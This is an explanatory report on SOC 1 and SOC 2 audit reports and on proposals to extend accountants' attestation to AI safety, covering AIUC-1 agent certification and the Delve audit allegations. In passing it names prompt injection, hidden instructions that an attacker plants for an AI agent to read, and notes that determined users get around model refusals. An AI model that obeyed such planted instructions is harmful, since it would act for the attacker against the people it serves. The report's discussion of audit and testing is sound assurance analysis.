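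The service auditor's opinion is conditional when a control objective depends on customers' own controls. Under AS 2601, the service auditor then adds that the provider's controls would achieve the objective if customers "applied the controls contemplated in the design". The service auditor also states that the examination included no work on any customer's controls.

SOC 2 reports contain the same condition. In Prog Leasing (2026), a SOC 2 Type 2 report on a US lease-to-own company for the year to June 30, 2025, management asserts that the company's own controls and the CUECs are both necessary to achieve its service commitments.

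If a customer ignores a CUEC, the provider can keep its clean opinion, but the customer may lose the protection. For example, if a retailer's payroll administrator resigns and the retailer does not tell the processor, the processor has no reason to close the account, and the former administrator can still log in. Sometimes another control limits the damage. Linford & Co describes one, operated by the provider, that could still leave the former employee with access for up to 59 days.

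The user auditor therefore has to determine which CUECs apply to the customer and whether the customer has put them in place. To rely on a Type 2 report, the auditor must also test whether those controls worked. If one is missing, the report alone does not show that the customer met the related objective, and the auditor will probably have to do more direct checking. The Financial Reporting Council lists missing CUECs among the matters the auditor may need to report to the customer's management and board. SOC 2 readers have to make similar checks themselves, and the accounting firm Wolf & Company, in *Understanding Complementary User Entity Controls*, tells them to document how their organization addresses each CUEC in the report.

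The number of CUECs varies widely between reports. CBIZ counted an average of 12.5 per report, with 14.7 in SOC 1 reports and 8.9 in SOC 2 reports. One report listed 79. The SOC 2 average is higher than the typical count because a few long lists pull it up. More than half of the SOC 2 reports had five or fewer, compared with 15% of the SOC 1 reports.

CBIZ thinks SOC 1 reports list more complementary user entity controls (CUECs) than SOC 2 reports because financial auditors scrutinize the lists and tell providers when something is missing. If so, some SOC 2 lists are short because fewer readers complain, not because customers have less to do. The AICPA's guide allows a SOC 2 report with no CUECs, but CBIZ finds it hard to imagine a modern service in which customers have no responsibility for controls, and advises readers to investigate any report that lists none.

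### Suppliers outside the examination

Providers also depend on other companies. A payroll processor may run its software on a cloud company's computers, which makes the cloud company a subservice organization. According to the PCAOB, the provider chooses between two ways of presenting such a supplier:

- Carve-out method: the provider's description covers what the supplier does but leaves out the supplier's controls, and the service auditor does not examine them.
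- Inclusive method: the description covers the supplier's controls as well as the provider's and keeps the two separate, and the service auditor examines both.

The inclusive method gives the reader more information but is hard to arrange. The supplier is usually not the service auditor's client, so the auditor may not be able to get evidence from it or a signed letter from its management. About 90% of the reports in CBIZ's later survey involved subservice organizations, up from 82% in its *2023 SOC Benchmark Study* (2023). Among the later reports that did, 96% carved out every subservice organization, and the other 4% combined the carve-out and inclusive methods, always between a parent company and its subsidiary. CBIZ considers the rarity of the inclusive method reasonable, since a company like Amazon could hardly take part in all its clients' audits.

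The PCAOB says that a service auditor may need to give a qualified or adverse opinion on a provider's description if it leaves out a supplier's significant work, even when the provider has carved out that supplier. But the provider ordinarily does not have to name the supplier, so a customer might learn that "a computer processing company" holds its data without learning which one. CBIZ recommends that providers disclose the names anyway so that readers can assess the risk.

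A provider that carves out a supplier still assumes that the supplier will do certain things, such as keeping strangers out of the data center. These assumed controls are called complementary subservice organization controls. They resemble CUECs, but apply to the provider's supplier instead of its customer. CBIZ counted about ten per report on average, but half of the reports listed five or fewer. The service auditor can suggest additions, but the provider's management makes the final decision. A reader who finds none should ask why, unless the provider has no suppliers that matter.

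If a carved-out supplier's work is relevant to the customer's accounts, ISA 402 requires the user auditor to go through the same steps for the supplier. This usually means getting the supplier's own report and checking that it covers the controls the provider assumed the supplier had. The customer often has no contract with the supplier, so the auditor may need the provider's help to get the report.

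The supplier's report may have carve-outs of its own. A cloud company might rent space in a building that another firm guards, and that firm might use a contractor to maintain its door locks. Each report can have a different period, different exceptions and its own list of CUECs. The payroll processor, as the cloud company's customer, is responsible for the cloud company's CUECs. If the processor neglects one, the cloud company's report will not show it. The processor's report will show it only if the processor's service auditor tested a control that covers the same requirement.

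The chain of suppliers can grow quickly. The companies whose reports CBIZ sampled used an average of 2.8 suppliers. If each supplier used 2.8 more, with no overlap, a customer's auditor would have about 11 companies to consider after two steps. Suppliers often do overlap, since many companies use the same few cloud hosts, and most suppliers far down the chain have little effect on any one customer's accounts. The auditor can stop where a supplier's work no longer matters to the figures, but judging where that is requires knowing who the suppliers are and what they do.

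### Bridge letters

The provider often issues a bridge letter to cover the gap between the end of the report period and the customer's year-end. In it, the provider's management typically says that its controls have not changed significantly since the period ended, or describes the changes. The consulting firm Clark Schaefer recommends asking for a bridge letter or a statement from management before buying a company whose SOC report is more than a few months old. Treating the two as alternatives is sensible because a bridge letter is only the provider's word.

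An independent auditor tests management's assertion in a SOC report, but not the claims in a bridge letter. Management can truthfully write in a bridge letter that the procedure for closing accounts has not changed since September, even though staff have stopped following it.

Under ISA 402, when a provider keeps the only records of a customer's transactions, its confirmation of a balance is not reliable evidence by itself, because it only repeats what those records show. A letter in which the provider vouches for its own controls has the same weakness. The letter is still useful, because any change it discloses shows the auditor where to look, and a refusal to write one is a reason to ask more questions.

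### A worked example

In this invented example, a payroll processor has 300 customers. Its service auditor issues a Type 2 SOC 1 report with a clean opinion, covering January 1 to September 30. The report carves out the company that hosts the processor's software, and its description lists 15 complementary user entity controls (CUECs). One of the processor's own controls is to close a departing employee's account within one working day. The service auditor tested 25 departures and found two accounts that stayed open too long, one for six days and the other for 11.

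One customer, a retailer whose financial year ends on December 31, paid $24 million in wages during the year, including $6 million from October to December. The retailer's auditor has already confirmed that the service auditor is a regulated firm, is independent of the processor, and worked under the US attestation standards.

The service auditor tested how the processor calculates pay and found no exceptions. The retailer's auditor can accept this as good evidence that, for nine months, the processor calculated pay correctly from the data it received. The retailer's auditor still recalculates some pay, but much less than would otherwise be necessary.

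Taken alone, the control for removing departing staff's access is weak. Removal was late for two of the 25 departures sampled, a rate of 8%, but the rate for all departures could be higher or lower. If the service auditor chose the 25 at random from a large number, the true rate could be as high as about 23% at 95% confidence. Even with no failures in the sample, it could have been as high as about 11%. Such failures are common. They account for about one in eight of the exceptions in CBIZ's survey, and KPMG's *Reimagining controls assurance with AI* (2026) finds that controls over system access remain an important cause of exceptions.

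The retailer's auditor needs to know whether a former employee of the processor could have diverted the retailer's wages. Another of the processor's controls reduces this risk by requiring a second employee to approve any change to a worker's bank details. The service auditor tested that control for the same nine months and found no exceptions. The retailer's auditor asks the processor, through the retailer, whether anyone used the two accounts after their owners left, and whether the processor looked for other late removals outside the sample. The processor sends logs showing that nobody used the two accounts, and says that it checked all the other departures and found one more late removal, also with no activity. The retailer's auditor can reasonably accept the risk to the wage figures.

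A customer worried about privacy might reach a different conclusion, because approving bank details would not stop a former employee from reading salaries. The retailer's auditor can disregard this risk because the audit is about the accounts.

**Hosting.** The processor assumes that the host restricts access to its servers and keeps working backups. The retailer's auditor gets the host's own Type 2 report through the processor. It covers both controls for the same nine months and reports no exceptions. It carves out the building owner's controls, and the auditor decides not to look into them because an intruder in the building would have little chance of changing the wage figures unnoticed.

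**The retailer's own controls.** The auditor finds that nine of the 15 CUECs apply to the retailer, and the other six concern services it does not buy. The retailer's managers approve pay changes before sending them, and its finance team compares the processor's reports with the approved data each month. The auditor tests both controls and finds that they worked. But a payroll administrator left in May, and the retailer did not tell the processor until August. The auditor looks for changes made with the administrator's login after May's departure, finds none, and reports the lapse to the retailer's management. The processor did nothing wrong, so the lapse does not appear in its SOC report.

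**October to December.** In January, the processor sends a bridge letter saying that its controls have not changed, but the letter does not show that they worked. The auditor therefore tests the retailer's monthly comparison for the last three months, recalculates a sample of December's pay and compares the total with the bank payments. Waiting for the next SOC report would not help if it also runs from January to September, because it would not cover these months either.

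| Matter | What the retailer's auditor can accept | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Pay calculations, January to September | The service auditor's tests | A reduced sample of recalculations |
| Two late removals in 25 | The tested approval of changes to bank details | Ask about activity on the accounts and about other departures |
| Carved-out host | Nothing from the processor's report | Obtain and assess the host's report |
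| CUECs | The list of controls that the processor assumes | Identify the relevant ones and test them at the retailer |
| October to December | The bridge letter, as a lead only | Test the retailer's controls and check payments directly |

If the retailer had skipped the monthly comparison, the auditor would have had much less evidence for the last quarter and would have needed more direct checks on the $6 million, or tests at the processor for those months. If neither had been possible, the auditor would have had to consider qualifying the opinion on the retailer's accounts.

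The other 299 customers' auditors can use the same tests of pay calculations, but the report gives them no tests of the CUECs to share. If all 15 CUECs applied to every customer, there would be 4,500 controls to consider across the 300 customers, and the service auditor would have tested none of them. Many of the 300 auditors will also ask the same question about the two late removals. The processor could avoid answering each auditor separately by addressing the question in the report's section for other information from management, which the opinion does not cover.

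## The case for extending SOC reports to AI safety

Supporters of extending SOC reports to AI begin by arguing that much of the arrangement used for payroll already exists. Accounting firms are licensed to perform examinations and must follow independence rules, and many customers already know how to ask a supplier for a report. Supporters think the main thing missing is a set of criteria for AI.

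### Why accountants think they suit the work

The AICPA and its Canadian counterpart, CPA Canada, made the case in *Closing the AI trust gap* (2025), the last of three papers in their joint series on AI. The paper defined assurance over AI systems and identified engagements that accountants could lead, according to a summary by the New York accountants' society, NYSSCPA, *CPA Canada, AICPA Report Highlights Importance of Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2025). The paper said that mistrust of AI was "at an all-time high" because of worries about privacy, biased algorithms and a lack of transparency. Many models are also black boxes: nobody can easily see how they reach a decision. The paper treats this as an operational risk because businesses that use the models may face unexpected errors, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*.

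The paper proposes applying what accountants already have to AI. CPA Canada's press release for the paper, *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI*, lists established standards, oversight models and professional judgment. In it, Melissa Robertson, CPA Canada's principal of research and thought leadership, said that most organizations already rely on SOC reports to validate their systems and that major players increasingly want the same level of assurance for AI.

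Her comparison is strongest for the standards. An examination under AT-C 205 can cover almost any subject, and its rules on missing records, reluctant managers and qualified opinions do not change with the subject. If an AI company had lost a third of its safety-test records, the auditor would already know how to treat the gap. Carrie Kostelec, who works on AI assurance at the AICPA, stresses in the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* that the profession's standards have "gone through due process".

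The licensing and independence rules for SOC reports would also apply to reports on AI safety. A US accounting firm needs a license to issue a SOC report and can lose it for bad work. It cannot own shares in a company it examines, and it cannot design the controls it will later test. Specialist firms that test AI models have no comparable licensing system, although many know far more about the models than accounting firms do.

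A SOC 2 report could also make secrecy less of an obstacle to outside checks. The Journal of Accountancy article notes that AI developers rarely let outsiders check their proprietary software. A developer might be more willing to open its records to one auditor with a duty of confidentiality than to hundreds of customers.

The accounting profession extended its methods from financial controls to security and privacy with SOC 2. Supporters can reasonably argue that it could do the same for AI safety.

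Accountants' suitability for this work depends partly on their expertise. The AICPA and CPA Canada represent people who would sell the new service, so their view on this needs some caution. The Journal of Accountancy article acknowledges that other professionals could do the work too, and says accountants must have the necessary expertise on their teams, including an understanding of code, data security and how to monitor a system after its launch. Richard Jackson of Ernst & Young describes pairing an auditor with an IT professional, which seems workable for a résumé-screening tool. But in a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, biologists and machine-learning researchers would make most of the important judgments.

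The criteria are the bigger difficulty, as several people in the same article acknowledge. Robert Seamans of New York University asks what definition auditors should test against, and thinks Europe's AI law may supply it. Jackson says auditors look to outside frameworks but need to supplement them, because an AI system that books vacations can tolerate far more error than one that performs heart surgery. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit software company Caseware describes a "scope negotiation" before the examination, in which the vendor considers which risks it is trying to reduce. This later helps determine the criteria. She expects many narrow, industry-specific criteria to develop if the US doesn't set its own standards soon.

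A vendor that helps choose its own criteria is much like a SOC 1 provider that writes its own control objectives. The auditor can reject an unreasonable set of criteria, but only if they know what a reasonable set would contain.

Kostelec also expects examinations of how a system functions to be more likely at developers, while those at deployers may concentrate on governance, meaning how the organization manages its use of AI. An examination of a frontier developer would need to cover both function and governance. For example, it would check whether a filter blocks requests for help with a pathogen, and whether the right executive saw the test results before approving a release. Accountants have much more experience with governance questions like the second.

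### What the developers' current reports cover

AI developers already commission SOC 2 reports, largely because businesses send them confidential data. A vendor comparison on stateofai.pages.dev gives the scope of two of these reports as of April 2026. OpenAI's report covered its API platform and the Enterprise, Edu and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not the free or Plus versions. It covered every SOC 2 category except processing integrity, for the period from January 1 to June 30, 2025. Anthropic's report covered the APIs and web applications for its Claude models, among other services, over a trailing 12-month period.

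This comparison is a secondary source and may lag behind the companies' own records. If it was current, a business choosing a supplier in April 2026 would have had evidence about OpenAI's controls only for a period that ended at least nine months earlier.

The comparison puts model safety and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) entirely outside the scope of SOC 2. Ethical use and the consent and licensing for training data are also outside it. This fits the five categories, which concern a provider's systems and the information in them. Suppose a paying customer asks a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous and gets a correct answer. The customer had permission to use the system, the system was running, the answer was accurate, and nobody else saw it. The incident might not count against the provider in any category unless the provider had promised that its models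 would refuse such requests.

Google's cloud business also has SOC reports, which cover its hosted AI services along with its other products. Anthropic and Google Cloud hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but those cover a company's management system for AI. None of these reports or certificates includes an independent opinion on the safeguards in a frontier safety framework. A developer's SOC 2 report can show a deployer how well the developer protects its data, but it probably won't show whether the weapons test took place before the last model release.

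### Reading AI into the existing criteria

The simplest way to change this would be to keep the Trust Services Criteria and treat AI as one more technology that the provider has to control. A provider chooses its own controls under SOC 2, so a developer could already add safety measures to its system description. For example, common criterion 8.1 covers how a provider authorizes, tests and approves software changes. Releasing a new model is such a change, so the developer could list the weapons test among its controls for that criterion.

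Some safety measures would fit the criteria more easily than others.

| Safety measure | Where it might fit | What a clean opinion could leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting which staff can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Security, under the criteria on access | Whether the limits would stop a skilled and well-funded thief |
| Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release | Security, under the criterion on changes | Whether the test would detect the ability |
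| Watching customer accounts for misuse | Security, under the criteria on monitoring | Whether misuse by a paying customer counts as a security event at all |
| Refusing dangerous requests | Processing integrity, if refusal is one of the developer's stated objectives | How often determined users get around the refusals |

Service commitments could fill some of these gaps, because the SOC 2 opinion covers whether the provider's controls were enough to meet those commitments. If a developer promised its business customers that it would finish the weapons test before every release, the auditor would have to consider whether the developer's controls made that likely. But a competitor could make no promise about weapons testing and get an equally clean opinion.

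The AICPA is revising the criteria. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that writes security guidance, said in August 2026 that the AICPA had proposed no AI-specific criteria. The Journal of Accountancy has since reported proposed improvements to the Trust Services Criteria, with comments open through mid-January 2027. It has also reported proposed updates to the SOC 2 description criteria, which govern what management must say about its system. KPMG, announcing a webcast on the changes, said it expected them to streamline the criteria and cover emerging technologies such as AI.

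The Alliance's statement is therefore out of date, at least in that a proposal now exists. How much the proposal will do for AI depends on whether it changes the criteria or only the points of focus, which a provider does not have to address one by one. The AICPA's 2022 revision changed only the points of focus. A new point of focus on AI would prompt auditors to ask about it, while a new criterion would require every provider within its scope to have controls that meet it.

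The changes may also be aimed at a different problem. KPMG lists where a service organization might use AI, including service delivery, the operation of controls, software development and monitoring. A payroll processor that uses a chatbot to answer clients' questions, or a model to flag suspicious payments, has to explain how it keeps those tools accurate. Criteria written for that processor would apply to thousands of ordinary companies and could improve their reports considerably, but could be of little use for assessing a company whose main product is the model.

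### Adding a second set of criteria

A SOC 2+ examination keeps the Trust Services Criteria unchanged and adds another framework. Baker Tilly explains that the report must include at least the security category plus criteria from an unaffiliated source, such as NIST 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls. Adding availability or privacy does not make a report SOC 2+, because both are already part of SOC 2. A provider also cannot add the Sarbanes-Oxley rules for public companies, because those concern financial reporting.

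Adding a second framework's criteria to a SOC 2 audit saves work where the requirements overlap. If both frameworks require a company to remove former employees' access, the auditor tests that control once and uses the result for both. The auditor's opinion then covers both sets of criteria. Some companies instead include a table matching their SOC 2 controls to the second framework in the report's section for other information. The opinion does not cover that section, so readers need to check where the second framework appears before relying on it.

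The most developed candidate for AI audit criteria is the AI Controls Matrix, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025. It extends the Alliance's older matrix for cloud services and contains 243 control objectives in 18 areas. Accountants already report on the cloud matrix together with SOC 2, and companies can list the result in STAR, the Alliance's public registry of security assessments. The Alliance has since opened the registry to AI as STAR for AI, and in 2026 it issued guidelines for accountants who examine companies against the AI matrix. With shared criteria, auditors would not have to invent their own for each client, and customers could compare suppliers.

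The matrix also assigns responsibility for controls to the parties in the supply chain, such as the cloud host, the company that trains the model and the company that builds an application on it. This could reduce confusion over who is responsible for a control, a familiar problem for payroll customers. For example, a bank that builds a customer-service tool on someone else's model may assume that the developer filters harmful requests, while the developer assumes that the bank does. The matrix shows each of them which controls the other expects it to run, but each would still have to confirm that the other's controls work.

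The matrix is based mostly on threats to the AI system, its owner and its customers, such as model theft, disclosure of sensitive data, and data poisoning (tampering with the data that trains a model). A report on the matrix would therefore give useful evidence about model theft, which safety frameworks also address. It would give much less evidence about whether a developer had measured its model's ability to help with a biological weapon, or what the developer would do if the result crossed a threshold.

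A developer could instead use its own safety framework as the second set of criteria. The framework is public, so readers could see what the auditor was testing against. But a phrase like "regularly evaluates its models for serious risks" is too vague to be a suitable criterion. The developer would have to rewrite much of its framework as precise commitments, such as "give the safety committee the results of the biological-weapons test before release". The auditor's opinion would mostly concern compliance, in Homewood and colleagues' sense, because the auditor would be checking the developer against thresholds the developer had set.

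### Reporting findings without an opinion

Companies can also hire an accountant for an agreed-upon procedures engagement under the US attestation standards. The accountant carries out specified steps and reports the findings but gives no opinion, so the engagement doesn't require a complete set of criteria.

For example, a developer might ask an accountant to list every model it released during the year and compare each release date with the date on the final weapons-test report. The accountant might find that the company released seven models, and that six of the reports were dated before release and one was dated four days after. A deployer could understand this finding without knowing much about auditing, and no current SOC 2 report seems to cover whether the final test report came before release.

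The standards for such work are fairly flexible. Since 2021, accountants have not needed a written assertion from management and have been able to issue reports for general use, so a developer could publish the findings. The company that hires the accountant must agree that the procedures suit their purpose.

The drawback is that the accountant performs only the listed procedures. In the example, the accountant would compare the dates without assessing the quality of the test, and would not look for models that the company used internally but never released. The developer could also choose only procedures that it expected to pass. The engagement would be more useful if a group of large customers or a regulator wrote the list, since they know which answers they need.

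Accounting firms sell several other services with similar names. *Closing the AI trust gap* notes that many firms offer AI work such as impact and risk assessments, as Accounting Today reported. Accounting Today's *Tech news* describes a KPMG offering that includes risk assessments of models, reviews of the design and effectiveness of controls, and hands-on testing. Accounting Today also reports that PwC offers a service called Assurance for AI, which its US assurance leader, Deanna Byrne, says can give boards, regulators, customers and the public confidence in AI.

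These services may produce anything from private advice to a formal opinion. Supkis Cheek told the Journal of Accountancy that her company uses the term "evaluation report" because the word "assurance" is regulated in many places and easy to misuse. A deployer that receives an "AI assurance" document should check whether it contains an accountant's opinion and, if so, under which standard.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

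AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, departs further from the SOC model. AI agents are systems that use a model to take actions such as issuing a refund or changing a customer's booking. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched the standard in 2025. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls address risks that ordinary security reports leave out, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

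Certification combines an audit with direct tests of the agent:

1. The vendor chooses the agent it wants to certify and an auditor that AIUC has accredited.
2. The auditor reviews the agent's production code, its configuration and its logs.
3. AIUC tests the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts, many based on real incidents.
4. AIUC decides whether to issue the certificate. It then retests the agent every quarter between annual audits.

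The accounting firm Schellman (2026) became the first authorized auditor in February 2026. Schellman said that AIUC does the technical evaluations and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence and writes the detailed report. Sensiba (2026), another accounting firm, received full accreditation by November after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, a company that makes AI for customer service.

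The tests give AIUC-1 an advantage over a report on controls alone because they show how the agent behaved. Quarterly retesting also suits products that change often. The period covered by the SOC report in the payroll example ended in September, so the report gave no evidence about the next three months. An AI company could introduce a new model in that time.

The tests still leave room for failures. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reported that the voice-AI company ElevenLabs had gone through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and that the results "proved the robustness" of its product. Even if an agent passed 5,000 independent tests chosen at random, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.06% at 95% confidence, or 600 failures in a million similar attempts. Real attackers do not choose at random but repeat whatever works. Aisha Tahirkheli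 of KPMG, which obtained a certificate for an agent that interviews KPMG staff, was more cautious, telling CFO Dive that the certificate is evidence of rigor but does not eliminate risk.

As with SOC 2, the vendor largely controls the scope of the audit. AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools and data the audit includes. A buyer therefore has to check that the certificate covers the agent it plans to use, with the same model version and tools.

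The more serious criticism is about conflicts of interest. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificate makes available. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* cites the critic Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. The article compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. A SOC 2 provider also pays its auditor, but the AICPA writes the criteria and does not decide which providers receive a clean opinion. For ISO/IEC 42001, an outside body accredits the certifiers.

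AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money directly. This is a reasonable argument, and an ordinary SOC auditor has no such direct stake in how the provider performs after the report. The strength of the incentive depends on the amounts involved. In a hypothetical case, AIUC might earn $50,000 by certifying an agent it should have rejected, adding a 1% chance of a $2 million claim. The expected loss would be $20,000, so AIUC would still profit on average even if it paid the whole claim. A few bad certificates could also damage its reputation and raise its costs. But AIUC describes "leading insurers" as offering the ElevenLabs policy, so it may bear only part of any loss.

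The incentive also covers only harm that leads to an insurance claim. A policy can pay when an agent gives a customer wrong information, the example in AIUC's announcement. The incentive would be much weaker for harm that nobody traces to the agent, or harm that far exceeds the policy limit. Those are among the harms that frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

### The AICPA's partnership with AIUC

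The AICPA has nevertheless chosen AIUC as a partner, as *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported on October 19. The two organizations call their certification the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the certification was in a pilot phase and would likely launch fully in early 2027. On December 2, the AICPA and CIMA, its sister body for management accountants, appointed Amy Pawlicki to lead "AI alignment and coordination" (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA and CIMA Advance Trust in AI with Appointment of Amy Pawlicki*). Her title probably refers to coordinating the two bodies' work on AI rather than to the alignment of AI models.

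The partnership supports the view that accountants can extend their existing assurance practices to AI, since the AICPA went from a general paper in July 2025 to a pilot in a little over a year. But the partnership addresses business risk from AI systems and agents, which is narrower than what a frontier safety framework covers. A customer-service agent could pass every test even if the company that trained its underlying model protected the weights poorly.

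The new service may take the form of a SOC 2+ examination. The title of a Journal of Accountancy podcast from November 24 refers to "SOC 2 plus AIUC-1", which suggests that AIUC-1 would supply the added criteria. If so, an independent accounting firm would give the opinion, and AIUC would no longer decide alone who passes, though it would still write the criteria. If AIUC also kept running the adversarial tests, the accounting firm would have to assess AIUC as it would any outside expert, including whether AIUC sells insurance to the company being examined.

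## The case that paid attestations would mislead

AIUC's several roles create obvious conflicts of interest, but an ordinary SOC report has one too, because the company being examined chooses and pays the auditor. Sceptics argue that this lowers the quality of the auditor's work, and that a weak report can do more harm than none because readers who trust it stop asking questions.

Suppose a software host asks two accounting firms for quotes. One wants $40,000 and ten weeks, and warns that it will probably find exceptions. The other offers a clean report in two weeks for $10,000. If the host's customers check only that a SOC 2 report exists, the second offer is better for the host on price, time and result, and the first firm has to cut its hours or lose the client. Quality can fall without anyone lying, because an auditor can ask fewer questions and accept weaker evidence while still believing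 that the work meets the standards.

Payment by the client produces this result only if readers cannot tell a thorough report from a thin one, or have no reason to care, and the penalty for bad work comes too late or is too small to outweigh the extra fees. Paid auditors do sometimes report bad news. More than half of the reports in CBIZ's survey contained an exception, although the sample may overrepresent careful firms.

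### The credit-rating precedent

Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, applies the argument to AI in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. He was replying to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, who proposes that the government set safety standards and license private organizations to verify that developers meet them. Developers that opted in would gain some protection from legal liability. Scholl expects the licensed organizations to do the minimum the government requires and to compete on speed and cost, because a stricter one would lose clients.

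Scholl's main evidence is the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans and paid credit rating agencies to rate the packages, and the agencies gave AAA, the safest rating, to packages that did not deserve it. According to him, if an agency's employee doubted a package, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified the agencies, but an agency that refused to give undeserved ratings would have lost market share immediately. The penalties for lax ratings took about a decade to arrive and never threatened any agency's survival.

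Scholl finds accounting only somewhat more reassuring. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after the fraud at Enron, the energy company it audited. But Scholl says governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because they worry about having too few left, so the biggest firms have less to fear.

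The bank analogy fits AI audits well on the choice of examiner, because a developer that disliked one auditor's questions could also hire another. The pressure on auditors to keep clients might even be greater, because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor with 300 clients of equal size loses a third of one percent of its fees when one leaves, while an auditor that specializes in frontier developers might have only four and lose a quarter.

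Buyers of AI systems could also be less demanding than buyers in finance were. Scholl points out that the banks at least knew what they stood to lose. The buyer of a building wants strict fire codes because the building might burn down. But a company buying an AI system might see light oversight as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features, and it would bear little of the loss if the model helped a stranger make a weapon.

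Credit raters and SOC auditors judge different things, which weakens the analogy between them. A credit rating is a forecast of whether borrowers will repay, so an inaccurate rating may look fine until they default. A SOC auditor mostly judges past events, such as whether a software host closed 40 accounts on time. Another auditor with the same records can repeat the tests a month later and catch careless work. A Type 2 report also describes each test, whereas a rating reduces the judgment to a few letters.

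This advantage shrinks as an AI audit moves from checking compliance toward judging adequacy. An auditor who checks whether a developer ran its weapons test before a release is verifying a past event, but one who judges whether the developer's safeguards would stop a skilled attacker next year is making a forecast. An auditor paid for an opinion on that would be in nearly the same position as a rating agency.

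### The "fast and easy" market

SOC 2 is a reasonable test of the sceptics' argument, since the examined company pays for the report and many customers read only the opinion. Some accountants who do the work think quality is already suffering. Sean Linton of the accounting firm EisnerAmper, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, said in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (February 2026) that speed may be reducing quality and objectivity.

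The warning is about the dozens of vendors that now sell SOC 2 preparation software. Some promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours, although SOC 2 examinations never use that term. Most vendors cannot sign a report themselves, so they refer customers to accounting firms, which are often small and sometimes have overseas operations. Some of the marketing alludes to thousands of reports a year. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, another member of the working group, described firms whose reports differ only in the client's logo. Linton added that mid-sized accounting firms face intense pressure on fees.

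Client referrals give a vendor power over the auditor. An audit firm with 400 small clients can risk annoying any one of them. If a single vendor refers all 400, the firm in effect has one large client, whose business depends on quick, clean reports.

Linton and his colleagues work for firms that lose business to cheaper competitors, and they gave no figures on how many reports are poor. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. Software that collects access records directly from a client's systems can indeed give better evidence than screenshots that the client picks. But an auditor who relies on the software may stop asking what it leaves out.

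In the press release *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), Jake Nix, chief growth officer of the compliance consultancy RISCPoint, says that a growing number of audit firms own shares in the platforms that design their clients' controls. He argues that the AICPA's code forbids this and that neither disclosure nor internal firewalls can fix the problem. If he is right, these auditors are examining work in which they have a financial stake. However, the release gives no numbers, and RISCPoint has a commercial interest in the subject.

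### The Delve allegations

The best-known dispute about SOC 2 quality concerns Delve, a compliance software startup founded in 2023 and soon valued at $300 million. In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of its customers to say that a publicly accessible spreadsheet linked to their draft audit reports, and that Delve had produced the reports fraudulently.

In March 2026, an anonymous author who claimed to work for one of those customers published an analysis of the leaked files, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). It counted 494 SOC 2 reports, of which 259 were Type 2, and a search for repeated text found one stock sentence about security software in 493 of the 494. This is weak evidence of fraud, because the sentence comes from the description of the company's system, and companies that use the same software may well adopt the same wording. Nor does it mean that the 493 reports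 were identical.

The test results are harder to explain. In all 259 Type 2 reports, the auditor's section stated that four controls could not be tested because nothing had happened to trigger them. According to the reports, no company had reported a security incident, made a significant change in key staff or lost a customer. The result for a cybersecurity insurance control mentioned incidents but not insurance, and the sentence on security incidents was missing the same word in every report.

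If each company had a 99% chance of having no significant change in key staff during the period, which is generous for startups, and the companies were independent of each other, the chance that none of the 259 had such a change would be about 7%. Each company's chance would have to be about 99.7% for that figure to reach 50%. Some of the drafts also contained the auditor's opinion and test results before the customer had supplied a description of its business, so these conclusions almost certainly came from a template.

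But these were drafts, and if the auditors later ran their own tests and corrected the text, the template was only a careless starting point. DeepDelver alleges that the auditors signed without real checks and that Delve supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. Comparing the signed reports with the drafts and reading the auditors' working papers would probably settle most of this.

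Delve denies the allegations. According to *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research company IANS, Delve says that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that customers can choose their own auditor. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that Delve also argued on March 20 that overlap between reports is normal because most compliance platforms offer a fixed set of controls, and that its templates are only starting points. This accounts well for the shared descriptions, but it does not explain why auditors would reach identical results for hundreds of companies.

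In an April 3 video, Delve's founders called the posts a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and data taken out of context, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (The Tech, 2026). Kaushik said the attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretenses and taken company data. He also conceded that Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", according to *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* (Hindustan Times), and announced a new network of auditors and free repeat audits for all customers.

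Both sides accept that a leak occurred, since Kaushik had told customers in an earlier email that human error exposed a document with links to draft reports. Little else is certain. Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, has parted ways with it, but that proves nothing about the audits. No court or licensing board appears to have ruled on the allegations. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, written for companies that rely on these reports, says there is no way to tell how widespread such practices are, but suspects they are not the norm.

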